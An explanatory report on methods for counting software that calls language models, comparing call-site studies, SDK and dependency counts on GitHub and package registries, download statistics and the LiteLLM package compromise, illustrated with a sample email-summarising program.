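# Estimating how many components of deployed software call a language model

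## How software calls a language model, and why anyone would count the calls

A large language model is a statistical model, trained on a very large amount of text, that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Most people use one through a chat window, but a running program can also send a request to a model, wait for the reply and then continue, using what it received. A model call is one such request and its reply. The model may run on the same machine as the program or in a data centre operated by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

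Programmers use model calls for jobs that are hard to write out as rules. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, give typical examples: a model extracts the user's intent where an older program would have run a parser, or judges an action where the older program would have applied a fixed policy. A call site, in their terms, is the place in the code where a program builds a request, calls a model and uses the reply. They examined 40 popular open-source agents (software in which a model's replies determine the actions, usually in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line) and found 496 call sites in 13.4 million lines of code, or about one for every 27,000 lines. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two in 894,000 lines. These programs are built around a model, and call sites may well be even less visible in the code of programs where the model only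 does a side job.

### A program that summarises customer email

Take a shop that wants a short summary at the top of every customer email, and an alert when a customer reports something dangerous. In the programming language Python, the part that matters is about twenty lines long:

```python
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()    # reads the API key from the machine's settings

TASK = ("Summarise this customer email in two sentences. "
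        "Begin with URGENT if the customer reports a danger.")

def summarise(email_text):
    response = client.responses.create(
        model="gpt-6-astra",
        instructions=TASK,
        input=email_text,
    )
    return response.output_text

def handle(email, ticket):
    ticket.summary = summarise(email.text)
    if ticket.summary.startswith("URGENT"):
        alert_duty_manager(ticket)
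```

The first line loads a software development kit (SDK), here a library from OpenAI that sends requests to the model and receives its replies. The developer has already installed it with a single command. The request follows the pattern in OpenAI's *Developer quickstart*.

Next, the program creates a client, the object that sends its requests, and the client needs an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and the key is a secret string that ties each request to an account. Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes keys as static secrets that the customer generates once and passes with every request. The SDK reads the key from an environment variable, a setting stored on the machine, rather than from the code above, so the source code does not show whose account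 pays for the calls.

The request names a model and contains the standing instructions and the email. Many interfaces package such text as a list of messages, each labelled with its sender's role. The service returns a structured record, which in Anthropic's *Messages examples* holds the model's text, an identifier, the model's name, the reason the model stopped, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text). The service keeps no memory between requests, so a program that carries on a conversation has to send the whole history again each time. A ten-step exchange therefore takes ten model calls, quite possibly all from one call site.

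The program then saves the summary for a person to read. It also tests the first word of the reply and may act on it before anyone has read anything. Acting on replies in this way is common in agents. Of the 917 distinct outputs that Weng and colleagues traced, 48% decided which operations ran next or themselves ran as code, and 71% went only to the program or to other models. The study included only systems in which a model takes part in decisions and excluded plain chatbots, so these shares are no guide to business software in general. Like the email program, STORM, a research-writing system in the sample, acts on how a reply begins. It uses a model to check whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". It accepts the topic if the reply begins with a lowercase "no" or if the model refuses to answer.

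### The same request without an SDK, and without a provider

An SDK is a convenience. Underneath, the program sends an ordinary web request, and a developer can write that request by hand with tools that come with Python:

```python
import http.client, json, os

conn = http.client.HTTPSConnection("api.openai.com")
conn.request("POST", "/v1/responses",
    body=json.dumps({"model": "gpt-6-astra",
                     "instructions": TASK,
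                     "input": email_text}),
    headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["OPENAI_API_KEY"],
             "Content-Type": "application/json"})
reply = json.loads(conn.getresponse().read())
```

The model receives the same request as before. The developer has to do a little more work, mainly setting the headers (the labelled lines that precede the body of a web request) and extracting the text from a nested record. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, an SDK sends the headers automatically and handles retries, timeouts and errors. The code no longer imports OpenAI's library, so the developer doesn't need to install it.

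A model on the developer's own machine takes fewer lines still. Ollama is a program that downloads models and runs them locally. By default, as Ollama's *Introduction* explains, it listens for requests at an address that exists only inside the computer, and the example request there carries no key:

```python
conn = http.client.HTTPConnection("localhost", 11434)
conn.request("POST", "/api/generate",
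    body=json.dumps({"model": "gemma3",
                     "prompt": TASK + "\n\n" + email_text,
                     "stream": False}))
summary = json.loads(conn.getresponse().read())["response"]
```

With a local model, no outside company sees the email, bills for the call or has a log of it.

Developers can also mix the two routes by keeping a provider's SDK but sending its calls to a different host. A teaching guide from the University of Virginia contains a short function that takes an address, a key and a model name, and works unchanged with OpenAI, Ollama or other hosts. Ollama gives instructions for pointing Anthropic's own SDK at the local machine. The SDK requires a key, so the developer supplies a dummy one, which the instructions mark as "required but ignored". An SDK's name in a program is therefore decent evidence that the program calls some model, but weaker evidence of whose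 model it calls.

### Packages, manifests and repositories

Most attempts at counting start from the traces that installed libraries leave. A package is a versioned archive of code that an installer can download and set up, and a package registry is a public store of packages. The main registries are the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python and npm for JavaScript. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* notes that a project's name on PyPI may differ from the name programs use to import its code.

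A manifest is the file in which a project declares the packages it depends on. The email program's manifest might contain one line, `openai`, which makes OpenAI's SDK a direct dependency. Packages usually have dependencies of their own, which the installer also fetches, and these are the project's transitive dependencies. If the shop's developer had used a ready-made helpdesk library that does the summarising through OpenAI's SDK, the manifest would list the helpdesk library, and the SDK would be a transitive dependency that the developer may never have heard of. A library like this, which passes model calls on for other code, is called a wrapper.

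Developers keep a project's code and manifest in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. Many repositories are hosted on GitHub, which lists the dependencies of each public repository by default. GitHub's *How the dependency graph recognizes dependencies* explains that the basic method is to parse the manifest and any lock file (a file that fixes the exact version of each package). This is a simple form of static analysis, which examines a program's files without running the program. The basic method finds transitive dependencies only if one of those files lists them, so it misses any that the installer works out during the build. For some languages, GitHub offers additional jobs that resolve the full tree.

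A dependency doesn't prove that software calls a model, because developers leave libraries in the manifest after trying them and import libraries that they never use. Static analysis can also search the source code for the functions that send requests. The security company SafeDep has a tool that does this to produce an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, AI libraries and agents in a piece of software. The list omits any SDK that the code imports but never calls. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), a study that traces which models public projects use, applies a similar rule and excludes repositories that have an import statement but no call.

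A count of mentions can be nearly double a count of confirmed users, depending on where the search begins. For *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (2026), Zine, Martinez and colleagues searched GitHub in mid-September 2026 for Python projects connected with OpenAI's SDK or with either of two libraries for running models directly, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. They kept public projects with at least 50 stars (a star is a user's bookmark) and some activity since the start of 2025, which left 10,283 candidates. Parsing the code confirmed that 5,398 of them, a little over half, used at least one of the three. Part of the drop came from loose search terms such as "text generation", so the result does not show that half of all projects with a model library don't use it.

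### From written code to a model call

Everything so far concerns code that somebody can read. Several more steps lie between a line of code and a working model call, and a count is possible at each.

| Link in the chain | The email program at this point | What one could count |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | The developer saves it in the shop's private repository | Call sites, files, projects |
| Code published | The shop makes the repository public or uploads a package to PyPI | Public repositories, packages, downloads |
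| Code deployed | A business installs the program on its support server | Installations |
| Code running | Copies of the program wait for mail | Running instances |
| Model called | An email arrives and one copy sends a request | Requests and replies |

A running instance is one copy of a program executing for a user or organisation. The word "component" could mean the unit in almost any row of the table, and the choice of unit changes the answer a lot.

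No fixed ratio converts the count at one link to the count at the next. Suppose the shop publishes its program, 30 businesses deploy it, and each keeps four copies running. One call site in one public repository then runs in 120 instances. If each instance handles 500 emails a day, together they make 60,000 model calls daily. A second repository with identical code may have no users, and would then add one to the count of published projects and nothing to any later count. Popularity on GitHub doesn't establish whether a repository is in use, because people star projects they never install.

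Not all software passes through every link in the chain. A company that writes a program for its own use normally deploys it without publishing the code, so a survey of public repositories cannot include it. The numbers can therefore go up as well as down along the chain, and even a large sample of published code does not set an upper limit on what is running. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that builds controls for agents, argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) that an agent nobody deploys is not a governance problem, and that a running workload whose credential appears in no code is a much greater concern.

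Providers of hosted models receive the calls. According to Anthropic, every response from its interface carries an identifier for the request and another for the organisation that owns the API key. Neither identifies the program that sent the request, so a shop that used one key for its email program and five other tools would look like a single customer from these identifiers alone.

### Who wants the number

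Security teams want to know what is inside the software they run so that they can find the affected systems when a component turns out to be faulty. A software bill of materials serves this purpose. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines it as a nested inventory of the elements that make up software. Governments have begun to ask for an equivalent for AI. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, reports that a G7 working group has adopted minimum requirements for one. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the US and four other countries published guidance on adopting agents carefully. Researchers count for narrower reasons, such as tracing which projects take on the licence terms of the models they load.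 Inside companies, the practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that the first step is an inventory recording which agents exist, who owns them, where they are deployed and whether they are active. One spoke of thousands of agents without clear accountability, though this was an impression rather than a count. Proposals for official registers of agents are based on a similar idea. It is unclear whether oversight can assume that such a list is complete, since a model call may take only a few lines in a program that nobody thought of as AI.

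## What counts as one model-calling component

Listing the software that calls language models requires deciding what one entry stands for. A model-calling component is any unit of software that contains at least one call site, whether a function, a class, a package or a whole service. An application is easier to recognise because it is the program as its users know it, including everything it needs to do its job.

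### The email program, counted in different units

Suppose the shop's developer notices that requests to the model sometimes fail, and writes a helper that tries again. Later the shop also wants the program to send each email to the right department, which takes a second prompt. The code that calls the model now looks like this:

```python
def ask(task, text):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
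            response = client.responses.create(
                model="gpt-6-astra", instructions=task, input=text)
            return response.output_text
        except APIError:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)      # wait, then try again
    raise RuntimeError("No reply from the model")

def summarise(email_text):
    return ask(TASK, email_text)

def department(email_text):
    return ask("Which department should answer this email? "
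               "Reply SALES, REPAIRS or BILLING.", email_text)
```

The function `ask` is a wrapper, because it sends whatever prompt another function gives it. Finally, a thousand shops buy the program, and each runs one copy on its own server. The table shows how these changes affect the totals, assuming that each copy handles 500 emails a day, that one first attempt in 50 fails and that the second attempt always works. The totals exclude any retries that the SDK makes by itself.

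| Unit | As first written | With the retry helper | With the second prompt | With a thousand customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places that call the SDK or the helper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrappers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Call sites | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Applications | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Running instances | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Requests a day | 500 | 510 | 1,020 | 1,020,000 |
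| Replies a day | 490 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The number of requests differs from the number of replies because a failed request gets no answer from the model, so it would appear in a log of network traffic but not in a log of model output. The number of running instances depends on how the developer sells the program. If the thousand shops used it as an online service, four copies on the developer's servers might handle the same million replies, and the count of instances would be 250 times lower.

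People could reasonably disagree about how many call sites the program has after the second prompt. Searching for the SDK's function finds one line, inside `ask`, but looking for where prompts originate finds two places. Weng and colleagues treat a helper that plans for one caller and summarises for another as a single call site with two responsibilities. The email program fits that example, so the table gives it one call site. For much of their analysis, Weng and colleagues use a smaller unit, a call site paired with one responsibility, and count 579 of these at 496 call sites.

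The disagreement matters more when programs share code. Suppose the developer moves `ask` into its own package and ten other programs install it. Every model call that the eleven programs make now passes through one line in that package. A strict count would include only the package, because none of the eleven programs contains a call site. For most purposes this is wrong, since the eleven programs supply the prompts and act on the replies.

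### From 1,226 candidates to 496 call sites

The October 2026 study by Weng and colleagues shows that counting call sites takes a lot of work even when all the code is public. They chose 40 finished agents from popular agent repositories on GitHub, leaving out frameworks and demos. Each agent's core logic had to be public, and the researchers had to be able to trace what happens to the model's replies. Every system has more than 5,000 stars, and the median is 29,000. Together, the systems contain 13.4 million lines of code, excluding blank lines, tests, generated code and code copied from other projects.

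A parser-based search first looked for places that could reach a model's API or client library, following wrapper functions across files, and found 1,226 candidates. An AI agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol then inspected each candidate and classified it as a real model call, a wrapper or a relay (code that merely passes a call along). It had to cite the source lines behind each decision. The researchers attributed the wrappers and relays to the call sites they serve, which left 496. A count of raw candidates in these projects would therefore have been about two and a half times as high.

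Two of the paper's authors independently checked all 1,226 candidates, and a third settled their disagreements. The two scored 0.99 on Gwet's AC1 and 0.98 on the better-known Cohen's kappa, both measures of agreement that correct for chance and have a maximum of 1. So people who read the code closely seem able to tell a call site from the supporting code around it.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't measure how many call sites the search missed. Static analysis can overlook a call if the program chooses which function to use only at run time. The reviewers added missing sites when they noticed them, which is probably why Skyvern, a web-browsing agent, has 15 confirmed call sites from 14 candidates. But the paper doesn't report recall (the share of true cases that a method detects), so 496 may be somewhat too low.

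The number of call sites varies widely between systems. SWE-agent and Plandex, both coding agents, have one each, while JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, has 57. The median is between eight and nine. JARVIS has only 5,900 lines of code, or about one call site for every hundred lines, while Codex has one for every 447,000. Four of the 40 systems contain nearly a third of all the call sites. Multiplying a count of agents by the average, about 12 per system, would therefore be a poor way to estimate the number of call sites.

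A program with few call sites can still use a model heavily. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven rely mainly on one simple loop, in which the model reasons about the task and picks a tool, the program runs the tool, and the result goes into the next request. Every turn may use the same call site. Other programs spread their model calls across many call sites. STORM, a research-writing system, has 40 and passes text from one model call to the next in chains of up to 12 steps. If each of the 40 ran once, they would make fewer calls than one call site in a loop of 80 turns.

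A single call site can also reach several models if it calls a service that chooses among them, and the source code may not name any of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that Copilot Fusion, which GitHub launched in October, selects the model or mix of models for each step of a coding task.

### Counting prompts bound to tools

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, instead define a component as a single construct in the code, usually a class or a call that creates an object, that binds a prompt to a set of tools the model may use. They use this definition in HECATE, their tool for measuring how complex such applications are. Their running example is RoleZero, a class in the agent framework MetaGPT. It counts as one component, although it has 439 lines, 15 prompt templates and 12 call sites. The email program gives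 its model no tools, so it would count as zero components however many customers it had.

HECATE extracted 406 components from 29 repositories, and the researchers kept 118 from 18 repositories. They removed 138 configuration stubs, with a median length of one line, that all came from one project, ChatDev. They also removed anything shorter than 50 lines and kept no more than 20 components from any repository. These rules suit a study of complexity but would distort a census, because a ten-line component can call a model as often as a long one. In a spot check, 87–93% of the extracted components were correct. The researchers did not formally evaluate recall.

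The researchers also excluded systems that store their agents as rows in a database or describe them entirely in configuration files, because no class or object in the code corresponds to one agent.

Five projects are in the main samples of both studies:

| Project | Components, Xu and colleagues | Call sites, Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 7 | 3 |
| AgenticSeek | 4 | 18 |
| STORM | 3 | 40 |
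| Agent S | 2 | 33 |
| SWE-agent | 2 | 1 |

Some of the difference may come from changes to the code, since the papers appeared about three months apart, and some from HECATE's filters. Even so, one column probably can't be converted into the other, because Aider has the most components but almost the fewest call sites, while Agent S has more than 16 call sites per component.

Lines of code don't seem to help much with the conversion. Xu and colleagues found that components with more call sites tend to need more maintenance, with an average correlation of 0.38 that hardly changed when they controlled for code length. They conclude that the number of call sites is a design choice rather than a side effect of length.

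### When a model call makes a program an agent

The email program counts as "0 or 1" in the table's row for agents because it meets only part of the usual definition of an agent. The model's reply does determine an action, since the program alerts the duty manager if the summary begins with "URGENT". But the program has no loop, and the reply can only select between outcomes that the developer wrote in advance.

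Weng and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by classifying each output, meaning each distinct result in a reply, rather than the whole program. They call an output decision-relevant if at least one of its uses determines which operations run next, or if the output itself runs as code. An output qualifies if it can reach a decision, whether or not it changes anything on a particular run. In total, 437 outputs (48%) qualify. Of these, 401 determine which operations run next and 66 run as code, with 30 counted in both groups. Including outputs that reach a decision through another model raises the share to 54%.

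The program or another model is the only user of 73% of the decision-relevant outputs, so nobody sees them before they take effect. The email program has one output of each kind. A person reads the summary, but the program uses the department label to route the email without anyone reading the label.

A spam filter is a harder case. Suppose a model labels each incoming email as spam or not, and the program deletes the spam. The label is clearly decision-relevant because it determines what the program does next, as a label or score does in 17 of the 40 systems. But few people would call the filter an agent, because it makes one choice between two outcomes and receives no information about the result. Leaving it off a list of agents would miss some consequential software, since the filter can delete a customer's complaint before anyone has read it, but including it would mean including many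 ordinary classifiers too.

A chatbot without tools has the opposite profile. It runs in a loop, since each user message leads to another model call, but the user drives the loop and decides what to do with the answers. Weng and colleagues excluded plain chatbots for roughly this reason. The exclusion is sensible but fragile, because adding a web-search tool to the same request makes the chatbot an agent by most definitions, without necessarily changing the number of call sites.

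Agents can also create other agents. Rombaut describes coding agents in which the model can use a tool to hand part of a task to a sub-agent. If an agent starts five sub-agents to read five long complaints, and each finishes within two minutes, the source code may still contain only one loop and one call site. A list of running agents would have six entries for two minutes and one afterwards, and all six might share an API key. The count is six if an agent is anything with its own instructions and history, but one if an agent is something that a person deployed and is responsible for. The second definition seems more workable for a list that people have to maintain, though it hides most of the activity.

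Researchers who study agents also have trouble deciding what counts as one. Rombaut found that Aider, a coding assistant, gives the model no tools to call, because the user directs its movement through the code. Weng and colleagues nevertheless include Aider among their agents, and note that it adds to the conversation any file named in a reply. All 40 of their systems qualified because a model takes part in decisions, yet in four of them they traced no model output to control flow or execution. Call sites are also hard to classify, since 22% of them produce both decision-relevant outputs and other kinds.

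The decision-relevance test also misses some important outputs, because it excludes any that a program only stores as data. In TradingAgents, a financial system in the sample, prices that a model generates become fields in a trade. If a price had no other use, it would not count as decision-relevant, although a wrong one could be expensive. Recording what each reply can affect is probably more useful than deciding whether the program is an agent, but it takes much more work than counting programs.

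### Software that AI writes

Many of the largest published numbers about AI and software concern how people write code, including those in *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's report on activity on its platform. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that GitHub counted 110 million pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) in September that began with an agent's draft. That was about six times the March figure, and the share of all pull requests that began this way rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period.

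These figures describe who drafted the changes, not what the finished program does when it runs. A coding agent can write a payroll program that never contacts a model, and a developer can write the email program, which does, by hand. If an agent had written the email program, it would belong in both counts. The large amount of new code plausibly contains many new model calls, but a count of pull requests can't show how many.

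The two quantities are easy to confuse when searching repositories, because the names of AI products appear in both cases. Some developers add a line to each commit (a saved set of changes) naming the AI tool they used. Many projects also contain a file of instructions for coding agents. EconoTimes reports that, among repositories created during the year, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Such a file is evidence that somebody prepared the project for a coding agent, but not that the project's own software calls a model.

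Coding agents, which call a model while they run, drafted the 110 million pull requests. But many of those drafts may have come from copies of the same few products, so the figure measures how much coding agents do, not how many different programs call a model.

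## Packages and repositories that declare a model library

The easiest way to look for software that calls a model is to search for the libraries it declares, because nobody has to read the code that uses them. A researcher can search a package registry for words such as "LLM", or start from a known SDK and follow the dependency links to every package that needs it. A company that hosts code can check every repository it hosts for the names of known SDKs. These methods cover far more projects than the close reading behind the 496 call sites, but some of the programs they find never call a model.

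### GitHub's count of 1.13 million repositories

In its October 2025 *Octoverse* report, GitHub counted more than 1.13 million public repositories that imported an LLM SDK as of August that year. Developers had created 693,867 of them in the preceding twelve months. GitHub reported a 178% increase since August 2024, which implies a total of about 406,000 at that time.

On these figures, the total grew by roughly 724,000 during the year, and new repositories account for all but 30,000 of that growth. The rest would be older repositories whose developers added an SDK. Rounding and deleted repositories make this estimate rough, but it suggests that few established public projects gained a model library that year.

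The report's glossary defines an LLM SDK as the official libraries and tools that a model provider publishes for developers who use its models. It gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and AI21 as examples of providers. To measure usage, GitHub started from the models offered through its GitHub Models service, and it lists SDKs for DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral, Phi, OpenAI, Cohere, Llama and AI21. Anthropic is missing from this second list, and Google is missing from both. The second list may be incomplete, because GitHub says only that the SDKs "included" these eight. If it is complete, the 1.13 million repositories exclude any that use only Anthropic's or Google's SDK.

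Wrappers from other organisations don't fit the definition either, because no model provider publishes them. A project that declares only a wrapper would be counted if GitHub also followed transitive dependencies, but the definition doesn't specify whether it does. The report variously describes the repositories as using, importing or depending on an SDK, although a project can do one of these without the others.

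Another correction in the same report shows how much a detection rule can affect a count. GitHub originally reported that 846,000 repositories used Dependabot, its tool for keeping a project's dependencies up to date, based on a search for a particular configuration file. It later raised the figure to 2.66 million to include projects that had turned Dependabot on in their settings. The file search had missed about two-thirds of the repositories using Dependabot, even though GitHub was counting users of its own product.

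The report also gives a figure of 4.3 million AI-related repositories. It covers any repository that has an AI topic tag or that GitHub's classification method assigns to AI. These include general machine learning repositories, so the figure is not a count of software that calls language models.

### An old figure, and the temptation to scale it up

GitHub published the next edition of *Octoverse* on 28 October 2026. EconoTimes and *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) report its new totals for pushes, commits and pull requests, but neither gives a new SDK count. The 1.13 million figure is therefore still from August 2025, and the present number is probably a good deal higher.

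There is no good reason to expect this count of repositories to grow in proportion to commits, because a coding agent can add thousands of commits to one repository, which still counts once. According to Rojas, commits rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in a year. Applying the same growth to the 1.13 million repositories would give about 3 million, but that would not be a reliable update.

The definitions also change too much between editions to support this kind of scaling. For almost the same twelve months, the 2025 edition reported about 986 million commits and the 2026 edition reported 12.9 billion, about thirteen times as many. Private repositories probably explain much of the gap, since EconoTimes notes that the 2026 activity totals generally include them, while the 2025 figures cover only public activity unless marked otherwise. EconoTimes also reports that GitHub had to recalculate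 earlier years with matching definitions before it could compare the number of pushes. A new SDK count would likewise need an earlier count made with matching definitions before anyone could treat the difference as growth.

Rojas reports that GitHub describes its count of agent-drafted pull requests as a floor because it includes only the agents that GitHub can detect. The SDK count could be too low or too high, because it misses programs that call a model without a listed SDK and includes projects that declare an SDK but never use it.

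### Why 630 million is the wrong denominator

GitHub's SDK count of 1.13 million covers only public repositories. GitHub had 395 million public repositories in 2025, so the share is about 0.29%. Dividing by all 630 million repositories, which Heise's *GitHub* (2025) describes as software projects, gives 0.18%, but that total includes private repositories that the SDK count left out.

Most of those 395 million repositories are also poor candidates for using a model. People use repositories for lecture notes, coursework, personal websites and copies of other projects, as well as software. Many have been idle since before hosted language models were widely available, and GitHub's chart of SDK use starts near zero in 2021. New repositories make a fairer comparison, because their developers could have chosen to use a model.

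| Repositories with an LLM SDK | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 million public | 630 million public and private | 0.18% |
| 1.13 million public | 395 million public | 0.29% |
| 693,867 new and public | 63–72 million added public repositories | about 1% |
| 693,867 new and public | 24.0 million new ones in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript | up to 2.9% |

The third row has a range because the report gives an increase of 72 million public repositories in one place, but its figures for all repositories and private ones imply 63 million. The last row assumes that every new SDK repository uses one of the three languages, so its share is an upper limit. TypeScript is a stricter variant of JavaScript, and its packages also come from npm.

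The share varies by a factor of 16 depending on the denominator, and none of the four denominators is the software that people run. In 2025, 81.5% of contributions on GitHub (commits, comments, reviews and similar activity) went to private repositories. A business that adds a summary to its customer emails would most likely keep the code for it in a private repository.

### Searching the registries by keyword

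Package registries hold fewer idle experiments than GitHub because developers have to take the extra step of publishing. In the most detailed survey of these registries, *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (April 2025), Hu, Nie and colleagues set out to map the open-source packages that people use to build, run and maintain language models and the software around them. They searched PyPI and npm for terms such as "LLM", "GPT", "Transformer", "Chatbot", "Agent" and "Prompt", and collected 54,393 packages.

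The researchers then filtered the results in two stages. First, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, read each package's description and README (the introductory page that developers write for users) and labelled the package as related to language models or as uncertain. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed the uncertain packages, and a third settled disagreements. The filter removed about three-quarters of the packages:

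| Registry | Found by keyword | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 43,111 | 10,354 | 24% |
| npm | 11,282 | 3,132 | 28% |
| Total | 54,393 | 13,486 | 25% |

Hu and colleagues checked by hand a random 270 of the 13,486 packages in the final set, or 2%, and found 94.8% of the labels correct. This implies that around 700 packages in the set don't belong. Because the sample came only from the final set, the check mainly measures precision. It can't measure recall, which would require a sample of the 40,907 rejected packages and a way to find packages that the keywords missed.

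Some of the wrong inclusions are visible in the results. One frequently reused chain of dependencies in the final set begins with GraphQL Transformer, a tool for Amazon's Amplify platform that turns a description of an application's data into the services that store and deliver it. Its name matches the keyword, but it is unrelated to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The final set also contains pandas, a general library for working with tables of data, although the researchers meant to exclude general-purpose tools.

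A package can belong in the set without calling a model. Hu and colleagues sorted the packages by function. The largest group is 3,165 gateways that connect applications to models, and most of these gateways are presumably wrappers. But about 3,100 packages, or 23%, are in groups such as training frameworks, data pipelines and vector databases (which store text so that programs can search it by meaning). Many of those probably never send a prompt to a model. The count of 13,486 packages is therefore better evidence of how many tools exist than of how many programs use them.

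The search also depends on how developers describe their work. The README for the shop's email program might call it a helpdesk tool and never mention a language model, so a keyword search would miss it. The method finds packages that advertise their use of AI more reliably than those that use a model for a minor feature.

The 13,486 packages had about 213,000 versions, an average of nearly 16 each, so counting versions instead of packages would have produced a much larger number. On npm the average was 28.

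### A few libraries with most of the dependents

A dependent of a package is another package that declares it as a dependency. Hu and colleagues linked the 13,486 packages into a network with 28,704 dependency links and found that a large share of the links point to a few libraries. OpenAI's SDK, `openai`, had 1,891 direct dependents, pandas had 1,864 and Hugging Face's `transformers` had 1,043. The five packages with the most dependents averaged 1,207 each and together accounted for about a fifth of all the links. About 99.3% of packages had fewer than five dependents.

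This concentration makes it easy to start counting. A single query for the direct dependents of `openai` finds 1,891 packages, or 14% of the packages in the network, and including indirect dependents raises the count to about 2,485, or 18%. After the first few libraries, each further query adds little. Adding up the dependents of each library would also count some packages twice, since one package can depend on both `openai` and `transformers`.

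About a quarter of the packages in the network (3,356) have no dependency link to any other package in it, so following dependencies from a list of popular SDKs would not reach the whole network. On npm, the share is 34%. Some of these unlinked packages may be self-contained tools that never call a model, while others may send requests to a provider without an SDK. A researcher would have to read their code to find out.

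The network is also very uneven, which makes its size hard to estimate from a sample. Hu and colleagues divide it into 2,571 trees, each starting from a package that others depend on but that depends on nothing else in the network. The median tree size is two packages and the mean is 91, because the largest tree contains 5,205 and many packages belong to several trees. A random sample of trees would probably miss the largest ones and give an average that is far too low, but if it happened to include one, the average would be far too high.

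These are dependents within a set of packages that the researchers had already judged to be about language models. An accounting package that uses `openai` to read invoices would be a dependent on PyPI but would be missing from the 1,891 if its README didn't match a keyword. Most applications are missing too, whatever their purpose, because developers usually publish packages for other programs to build on. The email program would add nothing to the count of dependents, even with a thousand customers, unless its developer uploaded it to PyPI.

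### What the LiteLLM compromise showed about spread

LiteLLM is a popular wrapper that lets a Python program call models from many providers through one set of functions. In March 2026, two malicious versions of it were available on PyPI for 46 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who used PyPI's public download records to count 46,996 downloads of the two versions in that time. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM.

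The incident is useful for measurement because the period was short and the two version numbers were unique to it. Ordinary download totals accumulate over months, and it is hard to tell new users from old users who are updating. Here, each download means that some machine fetched this wrapper during a known 46-minute period.

It also shows how dependency links carry a package to people who never chose it. A manifest can pin a dependency, which restricts the versions the installer may fetch. The line `litellm==1.82.6` allows only that version, while `litellm>=1.80` allows 1.80 or any later version, and an installer normally takes the newest version allowed. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% had no pin that excluded the malicious versions. Anyone who freshly installed one of those roughly 2,060 packages during the 46 minutes could have received the malicious code.

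There were about 20 downloads for every dependent package. This ratio doesn't estimate users per package, because a program can use LiteLLM without being a package on PyPI, and a single machine can download it many times. LiteLLM's 2,337 dependents also don't show that it had overtaken OpenAI's SDK, which had 1,891, because the two counts are 11 months apart and Hu and colleagues counted dependents only within their own selection.

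### How downloads differ from installations

Most large software projects use build servers, which install a program's packages from scratch and test the program whenever a developer changes the code. Each installation can add to a package's download count. Suppose the shop's developer makes 20 changes a day to the email program and the build server downloads `openai` for each one. PyPI would record 7,300 downloads a year, even if nobody was using the program.

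Build servers alone could plausibly account for every LiteLLM download in those 46 minutes. GitHub Actions, which runs such builds on GitHub, completed 45.4 billion jobs in the year to September 2026, according to Rojas. That is about 4 million in an average 46 minutes. If 1.2% of those jobs installed LiteLLM, they would account for all 46,996 downloads. The true share is unknown, and many of the jobs have nothing to do with Python, but one organisation can run many jobs, so the number of affected organisations could be less than a tenth of the number of downloads.

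Mirrors also inflate the total. A mirror is another organisation's copy of a registry, and its software downloads new releases automatically, whether or not anyone wants them. PyPI's records include the name of the program that made each download, so an analyst can exclude downloads by the best-known mirroring tools. But a build server and a person may use the same installer, and the program's name would not distinguish them. The total Willison reports does not separate mirrors, build servers and people.

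Other practices make download counts too low. A company can keep its own store of packages, download each version once and install it on every machine it owns. Developers can also bundle a program with its packages into a container image, a file that runs the same way on different servers. If the email program's developer builds one image and sends it to a thousand shops, the thousand running instances can result from a single download of `openai`, instead of the thousand downloads there would be if each shop ran the installer itself.

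The errors in download counts don't predictably cancel out, so downloads are a poor measure of how many programs call a model. They are more useful for tracking one library over a short period, or for confirming that a library is in active use somewhere. Dependents are distinct, named packages, so repeated builds can't inflate their count, but the count includes abandoned packages for as long as they remain on the registry.

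### Languages beyond Python and JavaScript

Python, JavaScript and TypeScript account for 24.0 million of the 30.7 million new repositories in GitHub's six most common languages. The other 6.7 million use Java, C++ or C#, which are common in banks, large companies and industrial equipment. Java and C# have their own registries. C++ has no main registry, and many C++ projects copy a library's code directly into their own. A count that covers only PyPI and npm misses software in these three languages, and the Python figures don't indicate how much it misses.

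Go, a language common in server software, has a public index that shows how many other packages import each one. pkg.go.dev's *go-llm* (2026), the index page for a library that connects to models from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, lists no importers for a version from June 2026. But go-llm is also a program that people can run directly, with a command-line chat interface, a web server and a Telegram bot. Somebody could run the bot, calling a model for every message, without adding to the number of importers.

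## Confirming from source code that a model is called

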